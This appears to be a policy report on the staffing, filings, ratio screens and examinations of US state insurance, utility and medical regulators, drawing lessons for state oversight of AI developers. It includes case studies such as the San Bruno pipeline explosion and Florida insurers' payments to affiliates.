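# What small technical regulators can oversee: lessons from state agencies for AI oversight

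## Three kinds of state regulator and how many people they employ

In the United States, the states are the main regulators of insurers, local utilities and physicians. Each state has an insurance department, a public utility commission and at least one medical board. Their officials judge whether an insurer can pay its claims, what a household should pay for electricity and whether a surgeon may keep a license. The work is technical and the agencies are mostly small. A typical insurance department or utility commission has between 50 and 200 employees, and a few have fewer than 30.

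New York, California and Illinois have passed laws that put the developers of the largest AI models under some form of state oversight. The offices that carry out these laws share several problems with the older agencies. People who understand the technology are scarce, and the companies can pay them more than a state can. The companies also keep much of what they know about their systems private. Both kinds of agency have to keep up with technical change, but the similarity is weaker here because a power line or a life insurance policy lasts for decades, while a leading AI model is out of date within months.

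### Insurance departments

An insurance department's main job is to keep insurers solvent, because customers pay now for claims that may come due in thirty years. Its staff also license insurers and the agents who sell policies, review policy wording and prices, pursue fraud and take complaints. A single commissioner runs the department. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators set common standards and share staff, surveys the departments every year. According to its *Insurance Department Resources Report* (2021), voters elect the commissioner in 12 of the 56 states and territories. In the rest, commissioners are appointed, and the governor can often dismiss them at will. Some commissioners have a second job. Georgia's is also the state fire marshal.

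State insurance departments can fine an insurer, suspend or revoke its authority to do business and, with a court order, take over a failing company and either repair it or wind it up. In 2020 they suspended the authority of 90 insurers and revoked that of 18, and at the end of the year they had 195 liquidations in progress.

The same survey counted 10,857 full-time equivalent (FTE) staff at the end of 2020, where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. The newest total, in NAIC's *State Insurance Regulation* (2025), is 10,561 for 2024, with combined budgets of $2.02 billion. The staff total is approximate, since NAIC also lists New York's 845 employees as 7.56 percent of the national total, which would make that total about 11,200.

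The 10,561 employees average a little over 200 per department across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, but few departments are close to that average. In 2020, Texas (1,451), California (1,417), Florida (749) and New York (742) together employed 40 percent of the total. Kansas had the median department, with 111.5 employees, and Wyoming had 26. The Texas figure probably overstates how many people oversee insurers, since it includes nearly 600 "all other" employees.

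Few of the staff are actuaries, who calculate what future claims will cost. In 2020 all the departments together employed 259 actuaries, 108 of them in California, New York or Texas. Thirteen states listed no actuary on staff, though some of them may have had a supervisor with actuarial training. The departments also employed about 600 financial examiners, who inspect insurers' books, 685 financial analysts, and 208 examiners who looked at how insurers treat their customers. Roughly 600 staff investigated complaints, and about 600 more investigated criminal fraud. Some small departments use contractors to fill the gaps. Delaware, the legal home of 139 insurers, had 131 contract staff and 107 employees in 2020.

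The insurance industry pays most of the departments' costs. Excluding five territories that reported no figures, the average department in 2020 got about 81 percent of its funding from fees and assessments. Assessments are charges that the law imposes on regulated companies to pay for their regulator. Legislatures still generally decide how much a department may spend, and the state keeps most of what the department collects. In 2024 the departments collected $34.5 billion, mostly from taxes on insurers, and their budgets equaled about 6 percent of that sum. The New York department's budget has not kept up with the market, falling from 92 cents per $1,000 of premiums in 2015 to 60 cents in 2024.

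The number of insurers per employee varies widely between states. New York had 1,757 licensed insurers in 2024, or about two per employee. New Hampshire had 1,337, according to the state's edition of NAIC's *State Insurance Regulation* (2025). The New Hampshire Insurance Department's *The 174th Annual Report* (2025) lists 88 full-time and two part-time positions, which works out to about 15 insurers per employee. Wyoming had 55 insurers per employee in 2020.

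Those ratios overstate each department's workload, because departments divide the work. Each concentrates on its "domestic" insurers, the ones with their legal home in the state, and relies on other states to supervise the rest. Domestic insurers accounted for more than 99 percent of the financial examinations that departments completed in 2020. Wyoming had four domestic insurers. New Hampshire had 57 in 2024. Counting only those, its department had about one and a half employees per insurer, rather than 15 insurers per employee. The national figure is similar, at 1.7 employees per domestic insurer. Because each state depends on the competence of the others, NAIC runs an accreditation program that holds departments to minimum standards. NAIC is itself a sizable institution, with expected revenue of $178.8 million in 2026, about 9 percent of the departments' combined budgets in 2024.

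### Utility commissions

A public utility commission regulates companies that face little or no competition. One company can serve a whole area more cheaply than several, because a second set of power lines down the same street would waste money, but without a regulator that company could charge what it liked. Endorf, in *Research Note*, counted 53 state-level commissions, most of which oversee some mix of electricity, gas, water, telecommunications and transportation. Commissioners set prices, review companies' plans for future supply, write rules, open investigations and impose civil penalties. Much of the time they act like judges, taking evidence from witnesses and basing their decisions on the formal record.

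A panel of commissioners heads each of the 53 commissions. Thirty panels have three members, 19 have five and four have seven. Governors appoint the commissioners on 38 panels and voters elect them on 11, for staggered terms of four to six years. Pay varies widely by state. In 2023 the best-paid commissioner in California earned about $235,000, and the best-paid in Delaware earned about $35,000.

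The figure usually cited for commission staff is 8,126 people at 51 commissions. It comes from Mitnick's *8,126 Staff*, an undated column probably from about 2018. The average was 159, though 35 of the 51 commissions had fewer. California had 940 and Rhode Island had 10. Mitnick attributed the differences partly to the size of each state's economy and partly to the range of each commission's duties, since some also regulate railroads or oil and gas.

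More recent staff numbers are available for some commissions. New York's had 469 in Mitnick's count and was due to reach 628 in the 2025–26 budget, 50 more than a year earlier, according to PEF (2025), a union of state employees. The Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau's *Public Service Commission* lists 162.75 positions in 2024–25, close to the old national average, and the Oregon Legislature's *2025-27 Budget Review* lists 145.5 for Oregon. Some commissions are much smaller, with 55 in Idaho and 43 in North Dakota, according to the Montana Legislature's *Regional Public Service Commission/Public Utility Commission Fast Facts* (2024). The table converts two-year budgets to one year and divides them by the number of positions.

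| Commission | Positions (FTE) | Budget per year | Budget per position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2023 | 55 | $7.0 million | $127,000 | Montana Legislature |
| Wisconsin, 2024–25 | 162.75 | $33.8 million | $208,000 | Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau |
| New York, 2025–26 (proposed) | 628 | $149.3 million | $238,000 | PEF |
| North Dakota, 2023–25 | 43 | $10.6 million | $247,000 | Montana Legislature |
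| Oregon, 2025–27 (proposed) | 145.5 | $65.0 million | $446,000 | Oregon Legislature |

The last column shows why headcount is a safer measure of a commission than its budget. Oregon's figure is three times Idaho's, but personnel make up only 38 percent of its commission's spending, so the gap does not mean that Oregon pays its staff three times as much. Other budgets include money that only passes through the commission. The Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026) shows the commission's budget falling by 42 percent in one year, to $132.3 million, and the earlier totals included a fund for credits to ratepayers. Ballotpedia's *California Public Utilities Commission* gives a 2024–25 budget of $3.67 billion. That is almost $4 million for each of the 940 people in Mitnick's count, which cannot be the cost of running the agency.

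Mitnick's total counts engineers, accountants, economists and lawyers together. California's list of divisions gives some idea of the mix. Energy, communications, rail safety and safety enforcement each have their own division, as do the administrative law judges who conduct hearings. As with insurance regulation, companies cover much of the cost, and Maryland's commission gets most of its money from assessments on their revenue.

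The number of companies per employee is a less useful measure for utility commissions than for insurance regulators, because one commission may oversee both an electric company that serves half the state and a water company that serves a single subdivision. A commission's work comes as cases. In Wisconsin, three full-time commissioners decide every proposed rate change and construction project that comes before them, after a review of the whole record, according to the Wisconsin Department of Administration. The commission has about 50 staff for each commissioner.

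### Medical boards

Medical boards regulate individuals. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *U.S. Medical Regulatory Trends and Actions* (2016) counted 70 boards in the states and territories. A board licenses physicians, renews their licenses every year or two, and investigates when a patient, a hospital or another agency reports that a physician may be incompetent or dishonest. After a hearing, it can reprimand or fine the physician, impose probation, or restrict, suspend or revoke the license. Legally, the license is general rather than specific to a specialty such as surgery or psychiatry.

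Board members are typically volunteers, and in most states the governor appoints them. Most are physicians, and some are members of the public. Physicians' licensing and registration fees pay for the work, but the legislature usually decides how much of that money the board gets. Under the board members, an executive officer leads a paid staff of licensing specialists, investigators and attorneys.

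Staff totals for medical boards are harder to interpret than those for the other agencies. Some boards are independent, while others are part of a health department or another umbrella agency and may only advise it. Some share investigators and attorneys with other regulators, so a board's own payroll can leave out people who do its casework. The country has roughly a million licensed physicians, or some 14,000 per board. Even a board with 100 employees would have about 140 physicians per employee, too many for the staff to observe at work.

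### Information asymmetry and capture

Regulators also face *information asymmetry*, which means that the regulated company knows more about its own costs, risks or conduct than the agency does. A mechanic who says that a car's brakes need replacing knows whether they do and profits from the repair, while the owner can only pay, refuse or find another mechanic. Similarly, a utility that asks for higher rates knows whether its new substation had to cost so much. The gap is wider because companies have far more staff than their regulators. American insurance carriers employ about 1.2 million people, more than a hundred for every employee of an insurance department. A much larger department would narrow the gap but not close it, because the company learns these things by running the business.

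*Regulatory capture* happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public, because of money, career prospects, dependence on industry information or a shared outlook. It doesn't require bribery. A restaurant critic who eats free at the same dozen places, gets trade news from their chefs and hopes to open a restaurant can start writing kinder reviews without being bribed. Several ordinary features of the state agencies seem to leave room for capture, such as industry fees paying the staff and physicians judging physicians. Evidence on whether such features bias decisions comes later in this report.

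### Desk review, examination and independent testing

An agency can narrow the information gap at three levels of effort, which differ in how much the regulator has to rely on what the company tells it.

*Desk review* means reading, checking and comparing a company's filings without visiting the company. An analyst at an insurance department might compare this year's financial statement with last year's and ask why reserves fell while claims rose. Desk review costs little, and one person can cover many companies. Its weakness is that the company supplies all the numbers.

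In an *examination*, the agency uses its legal power to inspect a company's records, systems and staff. Insurance departments generally examine each company every three to five years, or sooner if something looks wrong. A financial examination is largely meant to verify the company's annual statement. Examiners can find what a filing left out, but they still work mostly from material the company created, and examining a company takes far more hours than reading its filings.

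*Independent testing* goes further, because the agency or someone it appoints takes its own measurement instead of relying on the company's. An inspector at a filling station, for example, pumps fuel into a certified can to check the amount shown on the display, and does not need the station's records. Such testing requires equipment, skill and a settled idea of what to measure, and agencies do not always have all three. Medical boards have had them only for initial licensing, when every applicant must pass a national examination of medical knowledge in addition to having a medical school's endorsement. Afterward, most boards ask for continuing education and a declaration at each renewal, and otherwise depend on somebody to report a physician's misconduct or poor care.

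## Company filings and what an agency can check in them

A *filing* is a document that a company must submit to its regulator, such as a financial statement, a rate request or a safety report. The regulator can confirm part of a filing through desk review, but the rest depends on facts that only the company has.

### Insurers' annual statements

By March 1 each year, an insurer files a statement of its assets, debts, income and claims for the previous calendar year. Its senior officers swear that the statement is true. The insurer also includes an opinion from an actuary appointed by its board on whether it has set aside a reasonable amount for claims it has yet to pay. That amount, the reserve, is an estimate and is usually a property insurer's largest debt. By June 1, an independent accounting firm adds an audit report. The insurer pays both the actuary and the auditor, and the actuary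 can be one of its own employees.

A clerk can check whether the statement is complete and signed, and whether its opening balances match last year's closing ones. An analyst can also compare insurers of the same type, because they all fill in the same form. Property insurers must also show how their past estimates turned out. If an insurer reserved $100 million for accidents in 2020 and now expects them to cost $130 million, the filing shows the $30 million shortfall, and the analyst can ask whether this year's reserve is too low as well. Departments automate many of these comparisons, as the next section explains.

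The insurer keeps the claim files, and only it knows whether a manager told claims staff to keep their estimates low in December. The auditor looks at a sample of files and confirms bank balances with the banks, so an audit is partly an independent check. An audit is less useful for checking reserves, because a bank cannot confirm what an open claim will cost.

### Insurance rate filings

An insurer that wants to change its prices files the proposed rates with data on its premiums, claims and expenses. Actuaries prepare the calculations. In Florida, a top executive and the chief actuary must certify a property insurer's filing under oath.

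The central calculation is short. Suppose an insurer expects claims to take 75 cents of each premium dollar at current prices. Expenses take another 30 cents, and the insurer wants 5 cents of profit. Expenses and profit leave 65 cents for claims, so premiums need to rise by 75/65 − 1, or about 15 percent, if expenses grow in line with premiums.

An analyst can redo this arithmetic, compare the claims and expenses with the annual statement, and question the forecast. It is harder to tell whether the 30 cents of expenses was necessary, because that depends on the insurer's contracts and internal costs. The insurer also gains from a high figure, since it supports a higher price.

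### Utilities' cost and safety reports

A utility's annual financial report follows a uniform system of accounts, so the same kind of cost appears under the same account number at every company. An officer certifies the report. When the utility asks for higher rates, it files a much larger set of documents, and its managers and consultants swear to their testimony. An analyst can check whether the totals match the accounts and whether the cost per customer is far above that of similar companies.

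None of this shows whether the utility needed to spend the money. *The Affordability and Climate Agendas Run Through State Regulators*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says that commissions mostly react to what utilities propose. In a rate case, though, staff can demand further documents through discovery, which a later section covers.

Gas pipeline operators also report their miles of pipe, leaks and inspections every year, and they report serious accidents separately. For large transmission lines, a senior executive certifies the results of the safety program. A clerk can calculate the number of leaks per mile and compare it with earlier years. Nobody can tell from a form whether a weld under a street is sound, and with old pipe the company may not know either.

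### Reports about physicians

Some reports that medical boards depend on are compulsory. Federal law requires hospitals and malpractice insurers to report to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal repository that opened in 1990. The NPDB collects reports of malpractice payments and certain adverse actions by hospitals and other health organizations, according to its *Data Analysis Tool*. *Protecting Patients from Physicians Who Inflict Harm* (Pendo, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) notes that nearly all states also require hospitals to tell the medical board about possible violations. In Alabama, the hospital's chief administrative officer must report a disciplinary action in writing within 30 days.

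A malpractice payment is fairly easy to verify, because it has a date, an amount and often a court file. But it is weaker evidence of a physician's competence than a hospital's disciplinary report, since insurers sometimes settle doubtful claims to avoid the cost of a trial. The disciplinary report is harder to check because it is based on internal reviews by the physician's colleagues, which the board often cannot see unless the hospital reports them.

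### San Bruno and records that were wrong

On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), one of California's largest utilities, ruptured in a residential area of San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. According to *Safety Recommendation* (2011) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigated, a weld in the pipe had a visible flaw when the pipe was installed in 1956, and the flaw grew until the pipe burst.

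PG&E first told investigators that the section of pipe that burst in San Bruno was seamless, meaning that it had no lengthwise weld. That description came from the company's main pipeline database, according to CPUC (2012), a report by staff of the California Public Utilities Commission. The section actually consisted of several short pieces that workers had welded together, and they had welded the lengthwise seams only on the outside. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that a visual inspection could easily have found this defect (*San Bruno pipeline explosion*).

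Someone who knew about pipes could have caught the error from the records alone. They listed 30-inch seamless pipe, which no manufacturer made at the time, according to a report on the NTSB's findings by PublicCEO, a local government news site. A search of the database for large seamless pipe would probably have found the entry. The NTSB concluded that the faults in the database should have been "readily apparent" to inspectors.

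The California commission audited PG&E's pipeline safety program in 2005, with help from the federal pipeline regulator, and again in 2010. The audits found almost none of the problems that the NTSB later identified. Under the federal audit protocol, inspectors had to verify that the company had checked whether its database was complete and accurate, but they did not have to check this themselves. The commission's auditors looked at some entries at random and confirmed that PG&E used cautious values where it lacked data. That precaution does not help when an entry looks complete but is false.

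The 2005 audit did find that PG&E lacked a process for deciding whether to install valves that close automatically or by remote control. In 2006, PG&E wrote a memorandum concluding that such valves would have "little or no effect" on safety. As far as the NTSB could tell, the commission never assessed that reasoning. When the pipe burst, PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas, and one of its managers later acknowledged that remote-controlled valves could have saved about an hour.

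Officials from both regulators told the NTSB that this kind of oversight is difficult. The rules let each company design its own safety program, so an auditor has to judge a technical argument instead of checking the program against a fixed standard. The NTSB accepted that the task was different but still criticized the audits for concentrating on paper records and plans. It wanted regulators to track results, such as incidents per mile of pipe and how many database errors a company had corrected. Companies would also supply those figures themselves, though they would find it harder to leave an explosion out of a report than a bad weld.

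A pressure test would probably have exposed the defect, whatever the database showed. In this test, the operator fills a pipe with water and raises the pressure well above the normal maximum. California began requiring the test for new lines in populated areas in 1961, and federal rules followed in 1970, but both sets of rules exempted pipes already in the ground.

### Florida insurers' payments to affiliates

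A filing can also be accurate but misleading if the profit is in another company. Florida regulators limit a property insurer's profit to about 4.5 percent, according to WLRN's *Secret study found Florida insurers sent billions to affiliates while crying poor* (2025). The limit doesn't apply to the insurer's affiliates, which are companies under the same ownership, so an owner can set up an affiliate to issue policies and handle claims, and have the insurer pay it a generous fee.

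The fee appears in the insurer's filings as an expense. Suppose that 10 of the 30 cents of expenses in the rate example above are the affiliate's profit. The services then cost only 20 cents, which leaves 75 cents for claims, so the insurer does not need an increase, even though the arithmetic in its filing is correct.

In 2021 Florida's legislature gave the state's Office of Insurance Regulation more power to demand information about insurers' affiliates, and the office hired a consultant for about $150,000 to study those affiliates. *Affiliated Fee Analysis Executive Summary* (Moenck, 2022) covers 53 insurers from 2017 to 2019. The insurers lost a combined $432 million, excluding one very profitable company. Their affiliates earned about $14 billion, or $1.8 billion excluding two national groups.

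The $14 billion is a poor measure of how much came from homeowners, because it probably includes income from national companies' other business, such as auto insurance. It also leaves out income from some affiliates whose accounts were missing. The affiliates also returned money to the insurers, which received $951 million in new capital and $208 million in waived fees.

Moenck's judgments on individual companies are better evidence. Of the 35 insurers that operated in one state or region, 19 paid fees that Moenck considered not "fair and reasonable," the standard in Florida's rules. Another five gave too little information to judge. Among 18 insurers with ties to national groups, Moenck found one unfair arrangement and could not judge 11. Total fees to affiliates ranged from less than 1 percent to 63 percent of premiums.

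Several insurers reported different amounts for the same affiliate payments in different parts of the annual statement and in their audit reports, and some left related companies off the list of affiliates. An analyst can find such mismatches by comparing the filings. To know whether a fee is fair, though, the analyst needs the affiliate's own costs, which aren't in the insurer's statement. Moenck recommended using targeted examinations to get the missing information and updating the analysis every year.

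The office did neither. It received the study in spring 2022 and left it as a draft. The legislature held two emergency sessions on the insurance crisis that year without seeing it. Reporters asked for the study in November 2022 and got the executive summary in December 2024. According to the Miami Herald's *Florida insurance regulators grilled about never-released study on industry profits* (2025), Michael Yaworsky, who became commissioner after the study, told lawmakers that an understaffed office may have dropped it during the crisis. He disagreed with the study's method and pointed out that 23 percent of the insurers had provided limited data or none, but said this did not make the conclusions wrong. He also said that affiliates had caused none of the recent insolvencies. Paul Handerhan, the founder of an industry trade group, told reporters that insurers did not move money to affiliates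 as a strategy.

Florida insurers continued to pay their affiliates, and the payments totaled $1.8 billion in 2023, according to a Weiss Ratings study described in FOX 13's *Insurance payments and the call for reform*. Florida law requires such payments to be fair and reasonable but lists only one factor for judging them, the actual cost of the service. A 2026 bill would have added other factors and required regulators to count affiliates' profits when they review rates, according to the Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis, *Property Insurance Affiliates* (2026). The House passed the bill 106 to 3, but it died in a Senate committee that March, according to the Florida Senate's *Property Insurance Affiliates* (2026) page.

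### Hospitals that never report

A hospital must report to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) when it revokes or restricts a physician's privileges, the permission to treat patients there, for more than 30 days because of competence or conduct. By December 2007, 17 years after the NPDB opened, almost half of American hospitals had never reported such an action, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Federal officials had expected about 5,000 hospital reports a year but received an average of 650, according to a summary of Public Citizen's research in the trade publication Becker's ASC (*Study Finds Hospitals Fail to Report Physician Discipline*). The proportion of hospitals that have never reported has changed little since then. Coronis Health (2023), a medical billing company, cites a federal figure of about 45 percent after 33 years.

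A hospital that has never reported has not necessarily broken the law. The country has roughly 6,000 hospitals, so 650 reports a year is an average of one per hospital every nine years, and a small rural hospital could go much longer with nothing to report. The forecast of 5,000 may also have been too high. Hospitals can also legally avoid reporting by limiting a suspension to 30 days, just short of the threshold.

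Other evidence suggests that hospitals do withhold reports. According to Pendo and colleagues, the Federation of State Medical Boards complained in 2016 that hospitals "regularly ignore reporting requirements" or send reports too vague for a board to use. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that five veterans' health facilities had not begun the process of deciding whether to report seven of their providers.

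Hospitals have reasons not to report, since a report can damage their reputation and finances. Pendo and colleagues found that 24 states authorize fines for failing to report, ranging from $500 to $100,000 for a first failure. Kansas sets fines by the day, and California sets a higher maximum for willful violations. The NPDB has also begun asking hospitals to attest, when they renew their registration, that they have submitted all required reports, according to OR Manager, a trade publication for surgical managers. An attestation makes it harder for a hospital to plead ignorance, but it is still the hospital's own statement about its reporting.

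### When misreporting pays

For a company that cares only about money, misreporting pays when

*gain > chance of detection × penalty.*

If the penalty for a false report is $1 million, about the scale of the fines in California's and New York's AI laws, and the chance of detection is 50 percent, the expected penalty is $500,000. A false report that earns the company $600,000 is then worth the risk. If the chance of detection falls to 5 percent, the expected penalty is $50,000, and a false report that earns more than that is worth the risk.

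Hospitals face even weaker incentives. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the largest fine that Pendo and colleagues found for a first failure amounts to an expected $10,000, far less than a busy surgeon brings in. In Florida, regulators fined Universal Property & Casualty $1.3 million in 2013, partly because an affiliate had made a $44 million profit while the insurer lost money. Some of that profit may have been proper, but if even a tenth of it was improper, the fine would have been too small to deter the company, even if detection had been certain.

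The calculation changes if a company that gets caught must also return the gain. Misreporting then pays only when

*(1 − chance of detection) × gain > chance of detection × penalty.*

With the same $1 million penalty and 50 percent chance, a violation is now worth trying only if the gain exceeds $1 million, instead of $500,000. Florida's 2026 bill would have required affiliates to refund improper payments, but it capped fines at $10,000 per violation. With a 50 percent chance of detection, an improper payment of more than $10,000 would still have been worth trying, unless the company feared for its license, which the bill allowed regulators to suspend or revoke.

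The inequality leaves out reputation, criminal charges and honesty, which keep many reports accurate even when lying would be profitable. It also covers only deliberate misreporting. If PG&E believed its database was accurate, a larger penalty for false reports could have helped only by giving the company a reason to check it.

### Agencies buried in material

A company can also overwhelm its regulator by filing too much, and penalties for false or missing reports do not prevent this. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this "information capture," the use of excessive information, and the burden of processing it, to gain control over an agency's decisions. When a federal agency writes a rule, the law requires it to consider everything that anyone submits. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can send comments, studies and follow-up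 memoranda for years. Groups with less money cannot keep up and drop out, so the agency hears mostly from one side. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and the company does not intend to overwhelm them.

Wagner blames the law for failing to make people edit what they submit. Most writers keep a document short so that someone will read it, but in rulemaking, a party that leaves out an argument may lose the right to raise it in court later, so its lawyers include everything. People who review utilities' rate requests would probably recognize this description, but the article is only indirect evidence about state rate cases because its main examples are federal pollution rules and it sets formal proceedings aside.

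Learner (2011), in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, agrees with most of this but argues that disclosure still helps outsiders. Learner, who runs an environmental legal advocacy group, recalls that consumer groups in rate cases in the 1980s and 1990s had to ask the utility for its federal financial filings, and the utility could delay and object until the groups ran short of money. Now anyone can quickly find the same documents online. Learner also thinks that agencies can issue orders, as trial judges do, that limit the material and focus it on the main issues, and that advocates do better by picking a few strong points than by answering every page.

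Learner's example works partly because federal financial filings follow a standard format, so a reader knows what to ask for and where to look. An insurer's annual statement also follows a standard format. It is very long, but the reserve is in the same place every year. A company that writes a safety plan of similar length in its own format can put the important number anywhere, and an analyst may have to read the whole plan to find out that the number is missing.

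## Ratio screens and examinations in insurance

Because insurers' annual statements follow a standard form, a computer can compare them all and pick out the companies that look weak. Insurance departments rely heavily on this screening. In 2020 they had 685 financial analysts for roughly 6,000 domestic insurers, or about nine insurers per analyst. Analysts use the ratios to choose which statements to read closely, and their findings help determine which companies examiners visit first.

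### Risk-based capital

An insurer's capital, which is what it owns minus what it owes, pays the claims that its reserves fail to cover. For more than a century, each state set a fixed minimum. According to NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Preamble*, the minimums protected the public reasonably well but ignored differences in insurers' size and risk. In 1992, NAIC adopted a formula for life insurers that accounts for both. Formulas for property and health insurers took effect in 1994 and 1998.

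Each formula multiplies items in the annual statement by factors that reflect their risk. In the formula for property insurers, $100 million of ordinary company shares produces a charge of $15 million, while the same amount of US government bonds produces no charge. Other charges cover reserves that may prove too low, premiums that may not cover future claims, reinsurers that may not pay, and hurricanes and earthquakes. (A reinsurer is a company that insures insurers.) The formula then combines the charges:

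*required capital = fixed term + √(charge 1² + charge 2² + charge 3² + …)*

The fixed term is mostly a charge for other insurance companies that the insurer owns, and the formula counts it in full. The formula squares the other charges, adds the squares and takes the square root, so charges of 30 and 40 combine to 50 instead of 70. The reasoning is that an insurer is unlikely to have its worst year for investments and its worst year for claims at the same time. That assumption is fair if the risks are unrelated, but in a crisis that hits both at once, 70 would be more accurate.

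Actuaries still argue about this part of the formula. In 2025 the American Academy of Actuaries told NAIC it was ready to revise the calculation for life insurers, according to *May 2025 NAIC Related Activity* (2025), a summary by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. The change would probably raise required capital overall, especially for insurers that own a lot of shares.

The last step is to halve the required capital, which gives the *authorized control level*. Regulators divide the insurer's actual capital by this level to get the ratio they watch, so an insurer that holds exactly the required capital has a ratio of 200 percent. According to NAIC (2024), regulators normally do not need to intervene when the ratio is 200 percent or higher. Below 200 percent, the law sets out four levels of intervention.

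| Ratio | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 150% to 200% | Company action | The insurer must file a plan to raise capital or reduce risk |
| 100% to 150% | Regulatory action | The insurer must file a plan, and the commissioner examines the insurer and orders corrections |
| 70% to 100% | Authorized control | The commissioner may take over the insurer |
| Below 70% | Mandatory control | The commissioner must take over the insurer |

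An insurer with a ratio between 200 and 300 percent may also have to file a plan if its results are getting worse. Under NAIC's model law, which states have adopted with variations, the insurer has 45 days to file, and the plan must include financial projections for several years. At the lowest level, the commissioner can delay action for up to 90 days if the insurer seems likely to recover by then. Under a rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature, an insurer can also fall to the authorized control level by failing to respond properly to a corrective order.

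*Risk-Based Capital Requirements*, an actuarial paper on the property insurers' formula, argues that the formula needs laws behind it that let regulators act against weak companies. Without such a law, a commissioner who wants to take over an insurer has to persuade a judge that the company is in danger, and the company can hire experts to argue that it isn't. With the law, a ratio below 100 percent is sufficient grounds for a takeover, which is a large advantage for a department with few lawyers.

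### A worked example

Suppose an insurer has a fixed term of $10 million, four charges of $30 million, $40 million, $20 million and $50 million, and capital of $75 million. In millions, the calculation is:

- Sum of the squared charges: 900 + 1,600 + 400 + 2,500 = 5,400
- Square root: about 73.5
- Required capital: 10 + 73.5 = 83.5
- Authorized control level: 83.5 / 2 = about 41.7
- Ratio: 75 / 41.7 = about 180 percent

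The insurer is at the company action level and must file a plan. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are unrelated. If the formula simply added the charges, required capital would be $150 million and the ratio would be 100 percent, the threshold below which the regulator may take over the insurer.

The square root also makes the ratio insensitive to the smaller risks. If the $20 million charge doubles to $40 million, the ratio falls only from 180 to 164 percent, and the insurer stays at the same level.

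Errors in the reserve have a much larger effect, because each dollar missing from the reserve overstates the insurer's capital by a dollar. If this insurer's reserve is $35 million too low, its filing still shows a ratio of 180 percent, but its true capital is $40 million and its true ratio is about 96 percent, low enough for the commissioner to take over the insurer. The NAIC acknowledges that insurers can change their ratios by making the assumptions behind their reserves stricter or looser.

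NAIC also warns against using the ratio to rank insurers. The formula identifies companies that may be weak. Among companies well above the thresholds, a higher ratio is weak evidence that a company is safer. State laws generally prohibit insurers and regulators from publishing such comparisons.

### Early-warning ratios and priority ranking

Risk-based capital mostly measures how much cushion an insurer has at the end of the year. The NAIC also calculates simpler ratios meant to show trouble while the cushion is still large. Property insurers have 13 of these ratios, each with a "usual range." The table lists five of the ratios.

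| Ratio for property insurers | Usual range | What an unusual value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Net premiums to capital | Up to 300% | The insurer has sold more than its capital can support |
| Change in net premiums from last year | −33% to +33% | It is charging too little to win customers, or losing them |
| Claims and expenses to premiums over two years, after investment income | Below 100% | It is losing money |
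| Change in capital from last year | −10% to +50% | It had large losses, or its owner had to put in money |
| Increase in the estimated cost of old claims, relative to capital | Below 20% | Last year's reserve was too low |

If an insurer with $100 million in capital raises its estimate of the cost of old claims by $30 million in a year, the last ratio is 30 percent, which is outside the usual range.

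An insurer collects premiums long before it pays most of the claims, so a company that charges too little can grow fast and seem healthy for years. The risk-based capital formula for property insurers therefore includes an extra charge for rapid growth.

Many unusual values are harmless. A new insurer will nearly always grow by more than 33 percent, and a healthy one may have an unusual year after buying a competitor. The ratios are useful because they take little work to produce. The NAIC calculates them for all the states from the electronic filings, so Wyoming's insurance department, with 26 employees, starts with the same list of warnings as Texas's.

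An analyst still has to find out what a warning means by reading the notes to the statement and the actuary's opinion, and by writing to the insurer with questions. The department then gives each domestic insurer a priority, typically from 1 for a troubled company to 4 for one that needs only routine attention. The ranking also reflects the auditor's report, credit ratings and earlier examinations. Analysts read high-priority insurers' statements first, follow those companies more closely during the year, and may ask for an early examination.

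### Examinations

States generally require a financial examination of every domestic insurer at least once every five years, regardless of how the department ranks it. If the country has about 6,000 domestic insurers, that means about 1,200 examinations a year. With about 600 financial examiners on staff, departments have roughly half a person-year for each examination, plus whatever contractors add. The time spent per insurer varies widely, since a large life insurer can occupy a team for many months, and examiners often cover several insurers in the same group together.

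Examiners used to check most items on the balance sheet, but they now concentrate on what is most likely to make the insurer fail. They start by reading the department's own analysis, the auditor's working papers and the minutes of board meetings, and they interview directors and senior managers. A chief executive who wants to double sales in three years and a chief actuary who worries about prices may describe the same company very differently, and examiners can use the difference to decide where to look.

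Examiners then list the main risks and test the insurer's controls for them. Suppose the risk is that staff record claims late, which would make the reserve too low. The insurer says staff enter every claim within two days. Examiners can pick a sample of claims and compare the date each letter arrived with the date in the computer. They check less of the claims data themselves if the control works, and more if it doesn't.

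The reserve is a large risk for most insurers, so the department's actuary may use the insurer's claims data to make a separate estimate of it. This estimate could reveal the $35 million error in the example above, which the capital ratio did not show. It is close to independent testing, although the data come from the insurer and the actuary relies on examiners' checks of the data against claim files.

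Under NAIC's model examination law, examiners have 60 days after the work ends to file a report with the department, and the insurer has 30 days to respond. The commissioner can then adopt the report, send the examiners back for more information or hold a hearing. Reports usually become public, but the working papers remain confidential, as does the letter examiners often send to management about lesser problems.

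Many departments hire outside accounting, actuarial or computer specialists for examinations, and the insurer usually pays them. An insurer also pays its auditor and appointed actuary, but it chooses them and can replace them. The department chooses the contract examiners and directs their work, so they have less reason to please the insurer. But they have some reason to please the department, and those paid by the hour gain from a longer examination. A department needs at least a few experienced employees of its own to judge whether the hours were necessary and the conclusions sound. The need is even greater for specialized work, such as reviewing insurers' pricing and AI models.

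### How the states share the work

When other states rely on an insurer's home state to examine it, a national company avoids 50 separate examinations. NAIC accreditation is meant to make that reliance safe. A committee of regulators from other states decides whether a department meets legal, financial and organizational standards, according to NAIC's *2025 Annual Report*. The committee has usually reviewed nine to 12 states a year, so each state comes up about every five years. In 2025 it re-accredited 10.

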